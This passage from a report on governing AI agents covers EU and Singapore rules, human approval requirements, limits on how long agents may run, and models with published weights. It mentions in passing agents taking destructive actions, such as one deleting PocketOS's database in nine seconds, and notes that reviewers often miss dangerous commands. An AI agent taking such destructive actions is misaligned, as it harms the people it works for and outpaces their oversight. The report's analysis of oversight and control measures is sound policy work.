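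Some observers saw the order as punishment. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. However, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

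Shevlane suggested that structured access could keep AI away from governments that would use it for political repression. The Pentagon dispute shows a difficulty with this idea, because a government has other ways to pressure a developer that refuses it.

The June order moved a decision from a company to a government department without placing it under public rules. Under such rules, Anthropic would have known in advance what kind of finding could lead to a suspension, and users could have seen the reason. When the government lifted the order, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards so they could test both before release. Anthropic also called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, which would reduce arbitrary treatment and also bind its competitors.

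### What official rules say about autonomy and staged access

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Overview* lists 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling a model, were due to begin.

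The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" among possible sources of risk. Its examples of safeguards include "staging the access to the model", for instance by "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring". If a developer can't show that the risks are acceptable, it must take measures such as "adjusting licenses or usage restrictions", or withdraw the model.

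A developer that follows the chapter may have to reassess a model before raising a limit on run length or number of calls, although the chapter sets no such limits itself. The developer must update its safety report when a change seriously weakens the case that the risks are acceptable. One of the chapter's examples is an "increase in inference compute", the computing power a model uses while it works, and longer runs use more of it. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to customers. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the safety case would no longer hold, much like the demotion triggers in a staged plan.

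In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs wrote that they had assumed only about five to 15 developers would have the chapter's duties. A company that only deploys an email agent built on someone else's model would not normally be one of them.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends that companies limit an agent's tools, autonomy and "area of impact". It advises them to "gradually roll out agents alongside continuous monitoring" and recommends controls that block an action outright over instructions in a prompt. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a government announcement, presents the framework as guidance.

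Under the framework, people should generally not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This restricts how far a user can relax an agent's limits, but it would not have prevented Malhotra's cleanup accident, because that agent had only Malhotra's own permissions. The framework's advice to give each agent the minimum access its task needs would have helped more.

One of its case studies shows how a company can vary autonomy by task. Dayos, a software firm, scored each type of request to its IT help desk by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

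| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Act once the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault, but act only after an engineer approves |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

The audits could miss a mistake for days, so this arrangement depends on Dayos being right that every action in the first group is reversible. In another case study, the drug company MSD is building software that enforces its policies while agents run. It plans to have this in place before allowing the higher levels of autonomy.

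| Rule | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the developers it covers |
| EU code of practice | No, but it is one way to meet duties under the Act |
| Singapore's framework | No |
| US order of 12 June 2026 | It was, until the government lifted it on 30 June |

### Should the law require human approval?

In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic argued against rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes. It wanted rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from fewer interruptions, but approving every action does take a lot of time. If 100 copies of the email agent each take 93 steps in a morning, and each approval takes ten seconds, people would spend almost 26 hours approving them. Approving only the 1,200 replies would take three hours and 20 minutes.

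Singapore's framework likewise calls continuous oversight of every workflow "impractical at scale". It still recommends human approval at important points, such as "high-stakes or irreversible actions", and regular checks on whether the reviewers are paying attention. Anthropic later found that testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which supports both parts of this advice.

Mitchell and colleagues took a stricter position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), arguing that the risks to people increase as they give agents more control. An advantage of banning full autonomy is that it doesn't rely on a tired reviewer to notice the one bad request in a hundred. But a ban would also rule out some useful agents that could do little damage, such as one that can only use a calculator.

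The two positions conflict less than they appear to. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a law could prohibit level 5 agents, whose users can only watch and press an off-switch, without requiring approval for every action at level 4. The harder disagreement is about whether people who can intervene will do so in time. Nobody could have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and staff at OpenAI saw warnings weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The power to intervene is therefore adequate only if another limit restricts what the agent can do before someone intervenes.

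A law could require such a limit without setting the number, as the US rule for stockbrokers does. It could make each company that runs agents justify its own limit by stating the longest it could take to detect a problem and the most harm an agent could do in that time. A fixed legal maximum of one hour would be simpler to check, but it would allow more actions as models got faster, and it would apply equally to an agent that labels emails and one that moves money.

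This approach needs a regulator that can tell a good justification from a bad one. The chairs of the EU's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. The approach also needs inspections, because the brokers' rule alone did not prevent Knight Capital's losses.

### Models with published weights

A developer can enforce limits on its customers only while their requests pass through its servers. Once it publishes a model's weights, whoever runs the model chooses the harness and sets the limits. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit group that includes AI companies, describes a chain of organisations that may adapt such a model, build it into a product, or host it for others, sometimes adding their own safeguards.

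A company that hosts a published model can count calls, cap the length of runs and close accounts, just as a developer can. But if one host allows 60 calls an hour and another allows 6,000, a user who wants more calls will choose the second, and a user with enough computing power can run the model without any limit. When only the developer hosts a model, the tightest of several limits applies, but a determined user of a published model faces only the loosest limit available.

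This matters much less for accidents. A company that runs its email agent on a published model can still limit steps in the harness and refunds at the payment service. Services that agents use, such as mail servers and code-sharing sites, can likewise limit requests without knowing which model sent them. Running its own copy of the model also gives the company some protection from the problems of June 2026, since no developer can secretly weaken the model's answers and no government order to a developer can switch off that copy.

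Models with published weights also reduce what a limit on a hosted model can achieve. In the Amazon researchers' tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was among the weaker models that could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so restricting Fable 5 could not keep that ability from attackers. When only hosted models have an ability, a limit gives defenders time to prepare before a published model catches up. The EU code similarly exempts a developer from its commitments to secure a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

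The code also lists withholding a model's weights "initially" as one way to stage access. Publishing the weights is then the last stage, and the only one a developer can't reverse. Before publishing, a developer therefore needs evidence of what the model does with no limits and no monitoring, and a clean record of one-hour runs on the developer's own servers provides very little of it.
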